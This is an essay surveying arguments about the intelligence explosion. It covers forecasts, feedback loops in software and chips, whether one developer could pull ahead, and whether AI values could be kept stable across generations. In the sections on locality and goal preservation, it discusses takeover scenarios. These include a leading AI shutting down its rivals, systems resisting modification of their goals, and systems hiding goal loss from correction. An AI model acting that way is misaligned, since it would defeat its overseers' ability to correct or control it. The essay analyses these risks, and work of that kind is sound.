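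Unlike the AI Futures Project, Christiano offered no model. In the lectures, which appear in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he said that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events could give the probability of a takeover, so any number was a subjective opinion. This is more honest than false precision, but it makes his estimates hard to check. If superintelligence doesn't arrive by November 2027, that will be only weak evidence against him, because he gave it a one-in-three chance.

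Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reached a similarly early date by assuming that the acceleration compounds, an extrapolation she calls naive. The date follows only if the feedback loop keeps strengthening, which is the point in dispute.

### Surveys, interviews and a scorecard

Large surveys include many more people, but their forecasts have gone out of date quickly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A year earlier, that date was 2060. In the same 2023 survey, the date for automating every occupation was 2116. Occupations are made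 up of tasks, so the two dates should have been close, but the difference in wording moved the answer by 69 years.

Some respondents also assessed an argument for an intelligence explosion in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast within five years. More than half gave it at least a roughly even chance of being broadly right. The same group of experts could therefore find an explosion plausible while expecting it to start decades in the future.

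Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They broadly agreed that AI would go from assisting researchers to developing AI by itself, but disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Company researchers see unreleased models, which is a reason to listen to them, but they have also chosen to work on a technology they expect to matter. Because the sample is small, the interviews are better evidence of what researchers disagree about than of how common each view is.

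The best recent evidence on forecasters' accuracy is the writer Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), which compared 18 months of AI predictions with what happened. Members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies tended to expect slightly too much. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, still expected the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, to be 32% at the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

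This is a serious problem for anyone who treats scepticism as the safe default. But it doesn't test take-off forecasts, because Todd scored predictions about things like benchmarks and revenue, which can rise quickly without any feedback loop. The errors also came from a single run of events, so a forecaster who missed one advance that raised scores on many tests could have been wrong many times for one reason. World population was also above von Foerster's curve for thirty years, and it would have been a mistake to conclude that the infinity he predicted was coming sooner.

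### Uncertainty makes early dates more likely too

The criticism of the single-event view seriously weakens forecasts that consist of one date. Such a date depends on the chosen milestone, the assumed curve and the estimated speed-ups, and changing any one of them can move it by years. The criticism doesn't show that an explosion must be far away, though critics often conclude that it is.

Suppose a forecaster's median for some milestone is three years away, and the forecaster thinks the true wait is equally likely to be longer or shorter by any given factor. If a typical error is a factor of 1.5, the milestone has about a 0.3% chance of arriving within a year and the same chance of taking more than nine years. If a critic persuades the forecaster that a typical error is a factor of three, both chances rise to about 16%. The added uncertainty makes an early arrival more likely as well as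 a late one. To make the early date less likely, the critic would need a reason to move the median later, such as evidence that returns to research are falling.

Mowshowitz concludes from this that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing important happens in 2027. He adds in *AI #194* that people who give an early date a real chance will not be discredited if that date passes without the event. Someone with a well-calibrated median should expect the event to come later than that half the time. This defence does not cover a forecaster who keeps moving the median and never accepts any result as a failure, because nobody can test such predictions.

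Single scenarios face a related objection, which is that adding details makes a story more vivid but less likely. If a scenario has ten independent steps and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%. The forecasters understand this. They introduced their scenario as a "best guess" about what the impact of superhuman AI might look like, in a passage quoted in Manuel's *AI 2027*. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that any specific guess about the goals an AI system would end up with is unlikely to be right, and recalled giving the story's version perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

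The defence is that a scenario is a tool for thinking, and a writer can't describe an average of many futures in useful detail. Writing one story from beginning to end means deciding who does what and when, which exposes gaps that a probability distribution would hide. It also gives critics specific claims to dispute. Because AI 2027 made specific predictions instead of vaguely warning that AI might progress quickly, its writers could find that research was speeding up less than expected in early 2026 and more than expected in November.

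This defence works for readers who treat the story as one possibility among many, but it is weaker when the scenario has a year in its title. When progress looked slow at the end of 2025, newspapers reported that the event had been delayed, although the forecasters had never been certain it would happen in 2027.

### Does it matter whether there is an explosion?

The economist Noah Smith thinks people argue about the intelligence explosion too much. On his blog, Noahpinion, he reasons that if an explosion begins once AI reaches some threshold, halving the pace of progress would only delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He argues that preventing an explosion would require a complete halt, which he considers impossible, and that alignment research could not keep up once one had started.

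He also doubts that an explosion would be more dangerous than the progress already under way, or even distinguishable from it. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that no human mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody calls that an intelligence explosion. At this rate, he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years, even without an explosion. The economic effects might be uneven either way. Factories adopted electricity quickly once it became worthwhile, and each new use of AI might likewise produce a small burst of productivity.

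Smith is right that a tenfold speed-up could be dangerous whether or not the underlying growth is explosive. His argument about slowing down is weaker. Two or five extra years could be enough to improve security at AI companies, train inspectors or agree on international rules, even if that isn't enough time to solve alignment. He also accepts that slowing down might help alignment research catch up if AI progresses steadily, but not if there is an intelligence explosion. By his own reasoning, a government deciding whether to slow AI development needs to know how likely an explosion is.

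## One explosion or several, one system or many

A government preparing for an intelligence explosion would also need to know where to look for it. The single-event view combines two separate claims, that there will be one explosion and that it will happen inside one system. But AI could speed up its own progress through several industries at different times, and each industry might have one leading system or thousands.

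### Three feedback loops

The standard growth equation describes better software running on a fixed stock of computers. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought treat this as one of three feedback loops:

- *Software.* AI finds better algorithms, training data and ways of using a finished model. The improved models then look for further improvements.
- *Chip technology.* AI takes over the research of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, so the same factories turn out better chips. Better chips can run more AI researchers.
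- *Chip production.* Robots mine the materials, build the factories and operate them. More chips mean more AI, which can design better robots.

These loops have very different delays. Training a leading model takes about three months, although engineers can improve a finished model much faster. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but if the stock of AI chips doubles every 12 months, as NVIDIA's sales suggest, the new chips will take about a year to match the old ones in number. New chip factories take years to build.

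Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to take over the three kinds of work in the same order. AI companies can record their own staff's work and train models on it. Much of the knowledge in chip research passes from master to apprentice, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

Three loops could combine in seven ways, but the earlier loops would probably keep running when the later ones started. That leaves three likely types of explosion:

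| Type | Loops it needs | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Months, to train a model | About 50% | Owners of existing AI chips and the best algorithms, mostly in the US |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months, to make new chips | About 75% | The same owners, with indirect influence for chip companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
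| Full-stack | All three | Years, to build factories | About 90% | Many industries and countries, including China and the Gulf states |

The percentages are rough judgements about what would happen once AI did all the relevant work, and they leave out regulation and conflict. They imply that the explosion most likely to accelerate is also the slowest to start. If robots can build everything a chip factory needs, including more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots' design then makes growth accelerate, unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

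Critics may be right that a shortage of computing power would stop a software explosion, but the other two loops produce more computing power.

The loops would also reach their limits at different points. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that software could become about a trillion times as efficient before it reached physical limits. Five of those twelve factors of ten would come from learning as efficiently as a person does, and the other seven, which are very uncertain, from going beyond that. Better chips could add another factor of a million, and more chips another factor of 100,000 with energy captured on Earth.

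In a "bumpy" scenario, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst, estimated to be roughly the size of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and then slows down. People who had lived through this first explosion might reasonably think that the danger had passed. Later, a second explosion begins slowly in the chip industry and eventually becomes extremely fast.

In their "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold, and the resulting technology greatly shortens the delays in making chips. The next explosion then starts before anyone notices a slowdown, and outsiders would probably see a single event. So the single-event view could be right about the number of explosions, but only if the software loop is strong and still far from its limits.

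The type of explosion also affects who gains power. A software explosion needs no new factories, so one country or even one company might pull far ahead before others could respond. In an AI-technology explosion, the leader would depend on foreign suppliers. A full-stack explosion would spread power most widely, since it needs mines, power stations and construction firms. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think it might favour authoritarian countries, which can often expand industry quickly, so power might spread among states without reaching most of their citizens.

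Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill admit that counting three loops is somewhat arbitrary. For example, one could split chip technology into two loops, because NVIDIA can change a chip design far faster than ASML can change the machines that print it.

### Could one project outrun the world?

Many developers could take part in a software explosion, or one could leave the rest behind. In the 2008 blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), Hanson called this question of locality the "real sticking point" between him and Yudkowsky.

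Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the improvements secret until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better ones. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never got far ahead of the rest of the industry, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that this was because useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

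Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair test because better tools did not change the engineers' brains. An AI system that rewrote its own code would be improving its own ability to make further improvements.

Yudkowsky also expected the gains to stay inside one system, because AI systems would struggle to share what they learn. If two systems running the same code each see an apple for the first time and form their own concept of it, their thoughts are then in different languages. Systems with different designs would find it even harder to exchange what they know. An AI system could therefore change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to another system. To adapt one another's improvements, systems would have to understand AI research, and Yudkowsky expected an explosion to have started somewhere before many such systems existed.

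Hanson replied that new technologies appear in many forms and then converge, as cars did after early experiments with steam. Developers who share standards can also share improvements, and loners who start from scratch rarely beat them.

Hanson separated a system's architecture (its few most basic design choices) from its content (the many smaller things it contains). If AI improves mostly by accumulating content, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any project getting far ahead. To get far ahead, a single project would need a long series of powerful insights about architecture. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it a millionfold, and Hanson thought even that would be nowhere near enough for an unnoticed system to take over the world.

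Five years later, Yudkowsky gave an example of each picture. China's economy could grow by 8% a year while Australia's grew by 3%, because China could import what other countries already knew. Chimpanzees fell further and further behind early humans, because the humans' genes did not spread to them.

Yudkowsky still leaned towards a single winner, because he expected the returns to self-improvement to be high enough to outweigh everything else. If a discovery led to superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would make the same discovery in that time. But Hanson's argument, and the fact that chess programs had improved faster once their developers shared code, made him take a worldwide explosion more seriously.

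Yudkowsky also pointed out during the debate that AI systems might keep pace with one another and still leave people behind. Nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain, so humanity would be like a country in which no one could invest. Hanson's argument, even if correct, is therefore a reason to expect many winners, but not a reason to expect a slow explosion.

### Services and societies

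Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that the loop required a single mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that studies of superintelligence usually imagine a rational agent pursuing its own goals, a model that began as an idealised human decision-maker. He started instead from how people produce AI systems and what they do. Research consists of tasks, so AI can automate AI research one task at a time. In the slides for his talk *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler 2019), he extended this to "recursive technology improvement" and finally to AI services for every human task and more.

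Drexler describes a feedback loop that runs through a whole research industry. That industry could also build agents that act on their own, but in a passage that EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes, he describes agents as products and not "a natural or necessary engine of progress".

Yudkowsky had already given a reason to doubt this in 2008. He argued that, just as an economy that can make toasters can also make dishwashers, an AI system good enough for biology research would be able to learn many other jobs. AI in 2026 partly supports both views. Companies sell it as a service, and at Anthropic it speeds up research mostly by assisting people, much as Drexler expected. But a few general-purpose models provide many different services, including coding, mathematics and customer service, which fits Yudkowsky's argument.

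The broadest case for many minds comes from three researchers in a Google team. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that the picture of one giant mind improving itself is "almost certainly wrong". They point out that earlier leaps in intelligence were social:

- Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew.
- Language let each generation start from what the last one had learned.
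- Writing, law and bureaucracy produced institutions that could do things no member fully understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without knowing how they affected the whole economy.

They expect AI to continue this series. Language models learn from the record of human communication, and people already work in shifting teams with AI agents. An agent can also copy itself, divide up a problem and combine the results. The next explosion would involve billions of people and eventually trillions of agents, and intelligence would grow "like a city".

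Evans and his co-authors conclude that expecting a "monolithic singularity" leads governments to try to prevent a technology that may never exist. They recommend putting as much effort into institutions for AI agents as into the agents. A courtroom works because the judge and the attorneys have defined roles, whoever fills them, and AI systems could have defined roles too. For example, a labour department's AI might check a company's hiring system for discrimination.

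The historical argument is about where intelligence comes from, and we can learn little from it about speed. Language and writing took thousands of years to change the world. Evans and colleagues write that the intelligence explosion is "already here", which is true only if weak recursion is enough to count as one. A society of agents also need not have many owners, since one company with enough computers could run a trillion agents by itself.

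### Debates inside a model

Their main experimental evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study that Evans and Agüera y Arcas also worked on. The researchers examined the text that reasoning models write before they answer a question. They gave six models 8,262 problems in areas including logic, mathematics and science. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards correct answers. The other four were ordinary models.

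A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then looked for four signs of conversation in each text: questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint, conflicts between viewpoints, and attempts to reconcile them. The researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built from the same base. After they adjusted for text length, DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely to ask and answer its own questions, 21 points more likely to change viewpoint, and 19 points more likely to reconcile conflicting views. In one chemistry problem, Gemini identified five characters in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, including a sceptical checker. It found only one in DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, which ended in a wrong answer.

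Kim and colleagues used a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, to test whether the conversational style improves the answers. They found a pattern of internal activity that goes with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", and changed its strength while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. A typical puzzle is to make 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised the model's accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

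They also trained two very small models on the puzzles, after showing them either dialogues or monologues that reached the same correct answers. After 150 training steps, one model got 40% of the puzzles right if it had started with dialogues and about 18% if it had started with monologues. The other model also learned faster after starting with dialogues, but a version that had seen neither eventually caught up.

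This is good evidence that arguing back and forth helps small models with puzzles. Evans and colleagues go further, writing that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of leading models on hard problems. The comparison on the 8,262 problems could show only a correlation, because the reasoning models differed from the others in more than style. The experiments that could show a cause used small models, mostly on arithmetic.

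It is also unclear whether conversation causes the improvement. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its results about six more times per puzzle, which a single careful thinker would do without conversation. Kim and colleagues attribute only about a fifth of the improvement to checking and similar strategies, but in that estimate they assume that they measured all the relevant strategies.

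A similar doubt applies to the characters. In transcripts of human debates with the names removed, Gemini matched 82% of the text to the right speaker when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This shows that it can separate real speakers, but not that it would find only one speaker in the notes of a person arguing with themselves.

Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the reasoning comes from a simulated group or from one mind that simulates a group. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes the second view in his newsletter Import AI (2026), writing that models have to represent other perspectives and other minds to solve hard problems.

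Either way, all the voices belong to one model with one owner, and the same training rewarded them all. If a model can get the benefits of debate by itself, it needs outside partners less. The study could therefore support Yudkowsky's case as much as it supports the case made by Evans and his co-authors.

### How far apart developers were in 2026

In October 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had stood for more than two decades. OpenAI released its work on 26 October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, so it could not have copied OpenAI's published proof. Fortnow noted that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The rivals were almost level and ideas spread quickly, which is close to what Hanson would expect.

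But a proof is unusually easy to share because anyone can read it, whereas the models that found these two proofs stayed inside the companies. The coincidence also shows only that two developers were near the frontier, not that there would be a city of minds.

Freely available models were months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best freely available model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap depends on the ability in question. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

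Improvements also pass between companies. The small model in Kim's main experiment, for example, belongs to Meta's Llama family but learned to reason from text that DeepSeek's model had written. Yudkowsky had predicted that it would be easier for AI systems to relearn things from shared data than to exchange thoughts directly. He was right about the method, but his argument needed relearning to be much harder than it has turned out to be.

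Public comparisons understate the gap because they leave out unreleased models. If the leading company keeps its best model to itself for three months, a free model that is three months behind the public ones is six months behind the company's best. The evidence from 2026 therefore fits a third view better than either side's: a handful of companies are near the front, and a larger group follows some months later.

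### How a small lead could grow

A lead of a few months gives a larger advantage when progress is faster, but whether that advantage keeps growing depends on the returns ratio *r*. Suppose two companies follow the same path, with one always three months behind. Before automation, each company's software doubles every 4.5 months. The table shows how many times better the leader's software is for three values of *r*, calculated from the growth equation.

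| Months since the leader fully automated its research | *r* = 0.727 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.386 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 15 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 14 |

The follower is never more than three months behind, but the leader's advantage in the last column grows from 1.6-fold to 14-fold. If *r* is below 1, the advantage shrinks. So Yudkowsky's expectation of a single winner depends on high returns, as he said himself.

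The size of the lead also depends on how quickly improvements leak to followers. In the last column, the leader would be only 3.4 times ahead at month 15 if the follower could copy everything within a month, but about 51 times ahead if the follower were six months behind. Hanson could therefore be right about AI today but wrong about an explosion, because a three-month delay is short when software doubles every 4.5 months but long when it doubles every two weeks.

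A minimum time for each round of improvement would help the follower. In Yudkowsky's most extreme local scenario, the nearest competitor starts only seven days behind. If every round takes three months, the leader is a full round ahead for one week in each round, and the two have completed the same number of rounds for the other 92% of the time. The leader would have to do something decisive in that week. Yudkowsky suggests the leader might shut its competitors down or restrict their growth, which would require power over the outside world as well as better software.

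### Many agents that think alike

Even if an explosion involved billions of agents, they might not behave independently. Copies of one model have had the same training, so they are likely to share blind spots. If one copy misjudges an experiment, a thousand others asked about it may make the same mistake.

Models from different companies can also fail in the same way, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did in the open-ended research tests by Kirgis and colleagues. But agents do not always agree, as in the boycott that Genewein and colleagues described. The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to how many independent judgements they make.

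AI might also weaken one of the main reasons societies have many decision-makers. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning cannot work because the necessary knowledge is scattered among too many people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, describe how powerful AI could change this by writing down local knowledge that previously existed only in people's heads and by processing far more information than people can. Both might let one organisation do what now takes a whole market. Intelligence may have grown through large societies in the past partly because no single mind could hold enough knowledge, and that limit might not apply to AI.

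Whether the idea of a single explosion misdirects policy depends on which loop is driving progress. Evans and his co-authors do not name a policy that it has misdirected, and some current proposals do not assume a single winner. For example, the auditors that GovAI's researchers want inside the leading companies would be useful whether one company or five were ahead. In a software explosion, most of the important decisions might be made inside those companies within a few months, leaving little time to build new institutions. A full-stack explosion would take years and involve many more countries, so a government that watched only the leading AI laboratories could miss robots building chip factories abroad.

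## Whether a benevolent outcome could be assured

I. J. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to stay under control. Other writers have argued that a good outcome could be assured. Some have thought that any sufficiently intelligent system would have good values. Others have hoped to design a first system that would keep its goals however often it rewrote itself. Still others think people only need to align the first superintelligence, because it can then solve every other problem.

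Some of these arguments conflict. A system that worked out better values than its makers had would not be keeping the goals they gave it. So someone who relies on intelligence to bring good values can't also promise that the first system's goals will last.

### Would greater intelligence bring better values?

As a teenager, Yudkowsky thought a benevolent outcome could be assured. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls that he had built his own moral code by reasoning, and that nobody could explain the prisoner's dilemma (a puzzle about when to cooperate) to a chimpanzee, so it seemed obvious to him that superintelligence would bring "supermorality".

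By 1997 he had a more elaborate argument, which he sets out in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* in order to reject it:

1. Either life has some meaning, or no outcome is better than any other.
2. If no outcome is better than any other, building a superintelligence is no worse than doing anything else, so this possibility can't affect the decision.
3. If life does have a meaning, people have failed to agree on it, so they need a superintelligence to find it.
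4. They should therefore build one. If it would wipe out humanity, either that is the right thing to do or nothing is.

Yudkowsky defended a version of this argument on a mailing list, where a member named Dan Fabulich objected that some goals matter to one agent and not to others (Fabulich 1999, *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*). For example, a patient's wish to recover is a real goal, even if nothing obliges every possible mind to share it. Yudkowsky later criticised himself on similar grounds. He had assumed that any mind that worked out what it should do would be bound to do it, and that this "should" meant what people mean by "right". In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he says he gave up this belief when he understood the general idea of an optimisation process, which steers the world towards some outcome, whatever that outcome is, as a chess program finds winning moves without evaluating whether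 winning is good.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to reach goals. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For instance, a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could rewrite itself might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is about what is possible, so it counts against a guarantee of a benevolent outcome but doesn't show that bad goals are likely. Carmakers could paint a car any colour, but most cars are white, black or grey. How likely an AI system is to have bad goals depends on how people build and train it.

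Chalmers traced the disagreement to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume thought that a perfectly rational being could have any values, while Kant thought that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings the relevant kind of rationality, an intelligence explosion would come with a "morality explosion". Chalmers leaned towards Hume but wasn't certain. He also noted a drawback of Kant's view. People would have less control over a system able to reason its way to better values, because it might reject the ones its makers chose.

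Even a truly moral AI might not favour people. The philosopher David Pearce is more sympathetic than most to a link between intelligence and benevolence. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he describes a "full-spectrum" superintelligence, which would understand what other minds experience as well as solve problems well. In the slides *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, he says that it would impartially weigh every first-person perspective, from those of bumblebees to those of planet-sized computers. If it grasped another being's pain as fully as its own, it would presumably have the same reason to stop both.

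But in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, an extract from the same essay, Pearce (2019) denies that such a being would be especially friendly to humans. He doubts that it would want meat-eating people to exist in their present form. He claims that it would be benevolent toward sentient life in general, so people who hope that superintelligence will look after humanity can't rely on his claim.

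Pearce's argument also covers a different process, an intelligence explosion in "organic robots", by which he means living things like us that learn to edit their own genetic source code. An AI company could instead build a system that is excellent at research but has no idea what pain feels like. Pearce could reply that this would not be full-spectrum superintelligence, but it might still be powerful enough to decide what happens to everyone.

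*A Critique of MIRI's "The Problem"*, a 2025 forum post, makes the stronger claim that recursive self-improvement necessarily leads to "Superwisdom" rather than to a system that wants humans extinct. This is true only if no system can become extremely capable without also becoming wise. AI's uneven progress in 2026 makes that hard to believe, because AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis while its judgement about open-ended research was still poor. If mathematical skill doesn't automatically bring good research judgement, there is little reason to assume that it brings good moral judgement.

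### Keeping the same goals through every rewrite

If good values don't come automatically, designers could try to build them into the first system and make them last. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) was one of the earliest detailed attempts at such a design. Yudkowsky has since told readers to treat everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as obsolete, but the book still shows clearly what the design would have to achieve.

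Yudkowsky compares designing a benevolent AI to planning a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes half as many people as expected will pay the toll, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many will drive across, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. A cautious AI designer should likewise plan for the hardest case, assuming that superintelligence arrives within weeks or hours, that nobody can switch the system off, and that the first version must contain no error it can't recover from. The system's "Friendliness" has to survive drastic changes in its intelligence, view of the world, design and even philosophy.

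He thought programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, so he wanted a system that would try to find out what they had meant and correct itself. According to an Alignment Forum summary, also called *Creating Friendly AI*, programmers could also ask the system for a "controlled ascent", in which it would delay a rapid take-off while they caught up.

*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a 2012 paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, argues that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits "if we can achieve it". It recommends ways to make a controlled one more likely, but does not claim that anyone could guarantee it.

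An AI system's goals might last partly because the system would want to keep them. Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced systems would protect their goals from modification, with a few exceptions. Yudkowsky and colleagues give the example of Gandhi, who doesn't want people to die and so would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, knowing that he would then kill people. An AI system with good goals would have the same reason to refuse changes that would damage them.

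But wanting to pass on a goal doesn't guarantee success. Many parents want their children to share their religion, and some of those children grow up to be atheists. Chalmers also describes a well-meaning system that has to create a powerful successor immediately to deal with a crisis and has no time to get the successor's values exactly right.

### Proving that a successor is safe

A mathematical proof could in principle remove this risk. Chalmers regarded provably friendly AI as an ideal worth aiming for, though he thought it optimistic to expect superintelligence to arrive that way. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found an obstacle even in an idealised case. Their simplest system takes an action only if it can prove, from a fixed set of mathematical axioms, that the action will serve its goal. Suppose that it is considering a more capable successor that would follow the same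 rule with the same axioms:

1. The successor will think of actions that the first system can't foresee, so the first system can't check them one by one.
2. The first system does know that the successor will act only when the axioms prove that an action serves the goal.
3. To approve the successor, it must therefore prove that whatever the axioms prove is true.
4. A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 blocks this step. If a set of axioms is consistent and strong enough for arithmetic, it can prove "if these axioms prove this statement, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove.

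The first system can therefore guarantee only conclusions it could prove itself, which defeats the purpose of building a cleverer successor. One workaround is to give the successor weaker axioms, because a stronger set can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each successor then has weaker axioms than the one before. A system that started with 50 such levels could approve a chain of 50 successors, and the last of them could not approve another.

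Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described partial ways around the problem, and real AI systems don't choose their actions by proving theorems. Their result shows that the argument needed for a guarantee was missing even for a very simple imaginary system, but it doesn't show that goals must drift.

Even a perfect proof that a system would keep its goal would leave open which goal it should keep. If developers make a small mistake in specifying the goal, a system that keeps it perfectly will keep the mistake too. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) claims that keeping a well-specified goal through many rewrites is fairly straightforward in theory, and that the hard part is finding a goal that would be safe to keep. It proposes that AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The 2013 result suggests that Yudkowsky underestimated how hard it is to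 keep a goal through many rewrites.

### Fifty generations at 99%

Even without a proof, developers might have good evidence that each new system would probably keep its predecessor's goals. But small risks add up over many generations. If each generation independently has a 99% chance of keeping the goals, the chance that all 50 of 50 generations keep them is 0.99^50, or about 61%.

| Chance of keeping the goal in each generation | After 10 generations | After 50 | After 200 |
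|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

The number of generations could be much larger. Yudkowsky and colleagues consider an AI system that makes a million changes to its own code in a row, none of them catastrophic. For a 99% chance of this, the risk of catastrophe from each change would have to be about one in a hundred million. No developer could establish that the risk was that low by testing a few thousand changes.

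The figures also depend on what counts as a generation. In the example based on Chalmers's argument, capability has to rise a hundredfold, which takes 49 generations if each generation improves on the last by 10%. It would take 7 generations if each doubled capability and 463 if each improved it by 1%. If every generation had a 99% chance of keeping the goal, the chance of ending with the right goal would be 93% after 7 generations, 61% after 49 and 1% after 463.

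A 1% improvement probably changes a system less than a doubling does. If the risk in each generation shrank in proportion to the size of the improvement, dividing the same progress into more generations would hardly change the total risk. So a claim that a system is "99% safe per generation" means little unless we know how much the system changes in each generation.

The assumption of independence matters just as much. Suppose there is a 99% chance that developers' methods are sound and work every time, and a 1% chance that they contain a flaw that ruins the goal in the first generation. The chance of success is then 99% after one generation and still 99% after 50. The 99% figure for the first generation therefore doesn't show whether the chance after 50 is 99% or 61%.

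The risk might instead grow as systems become harder to understand. If it starts at 0.1% and rises by a tenth with each generation, the chance that the goal survives 50 generations is about 30%, compared with 95% if the risk stays the same. A good result with today's systems therefore doesn't guarantee one with much later systems, though this calculation is not a prediction of failure.

### Systems that help people correct them

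In a 2017 essay, Christiano proposed aiming for corrigible systems, which would help people find out whether they had built the right AI, correct any mistakes and stay in control. Such a system would also help remove any flaw it noticed in itself or its successor. Christiano expected sufficiently corrigible systems to become more corrigible over time, much as a ball pushed a little way up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom. He has argued that designers shouldn't think of alignment as a precise goal that has to survive every rewrite unchanged.

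The long-run odds are much better if later generations can recover a lost goal. Suppose again that each generation has a 1% chance of losing the goal, but that the next generation has a 20% chance of recovering it after a loss. The chance that a generation has the right goal then levels off at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01), or about 95%.

This works only if people or other AI systems can still repair the damage. Suppose one loss in ten is permanent, perhaps because the system hides it or has become too powerful to correct. The chance of a permanent loss is then roughly 0.1% per generation, which accumulates to about 5% after 50 generations and 63% after 1,000. Even if a lost goal returned after ten generations, the system could have done something irreversible in the meantime.

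If Omohundro is right, slightly wrong goals would be hard to correct, because a system would try to protect those too. A murderer might refuse a pill that would make him peaceful for the same reason that Gandhi would refuse one that would make him want to kill. Christiano's answer depends on building systems that prioritize people's ability to correct them over any particular result. If developers managed this in the first few generations, while they could still check it, later generations might be much safer than the 61% figure suggests.

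### What evaluators and developers found in 2026

Nobody has observed fifty generations of AI systems designing their successors, but by 2026 there was some evidence about whether training gives a model the intended values in unfamiliar situations, and whether outsiders can tell whether it has.

The most encouraging results came from Anthropic's experiments on older Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Its own misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test in which it faced fictional dilemmas itself, a situation very different from those in its training. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the company's "constitution", its statement of how Claude should act and why.

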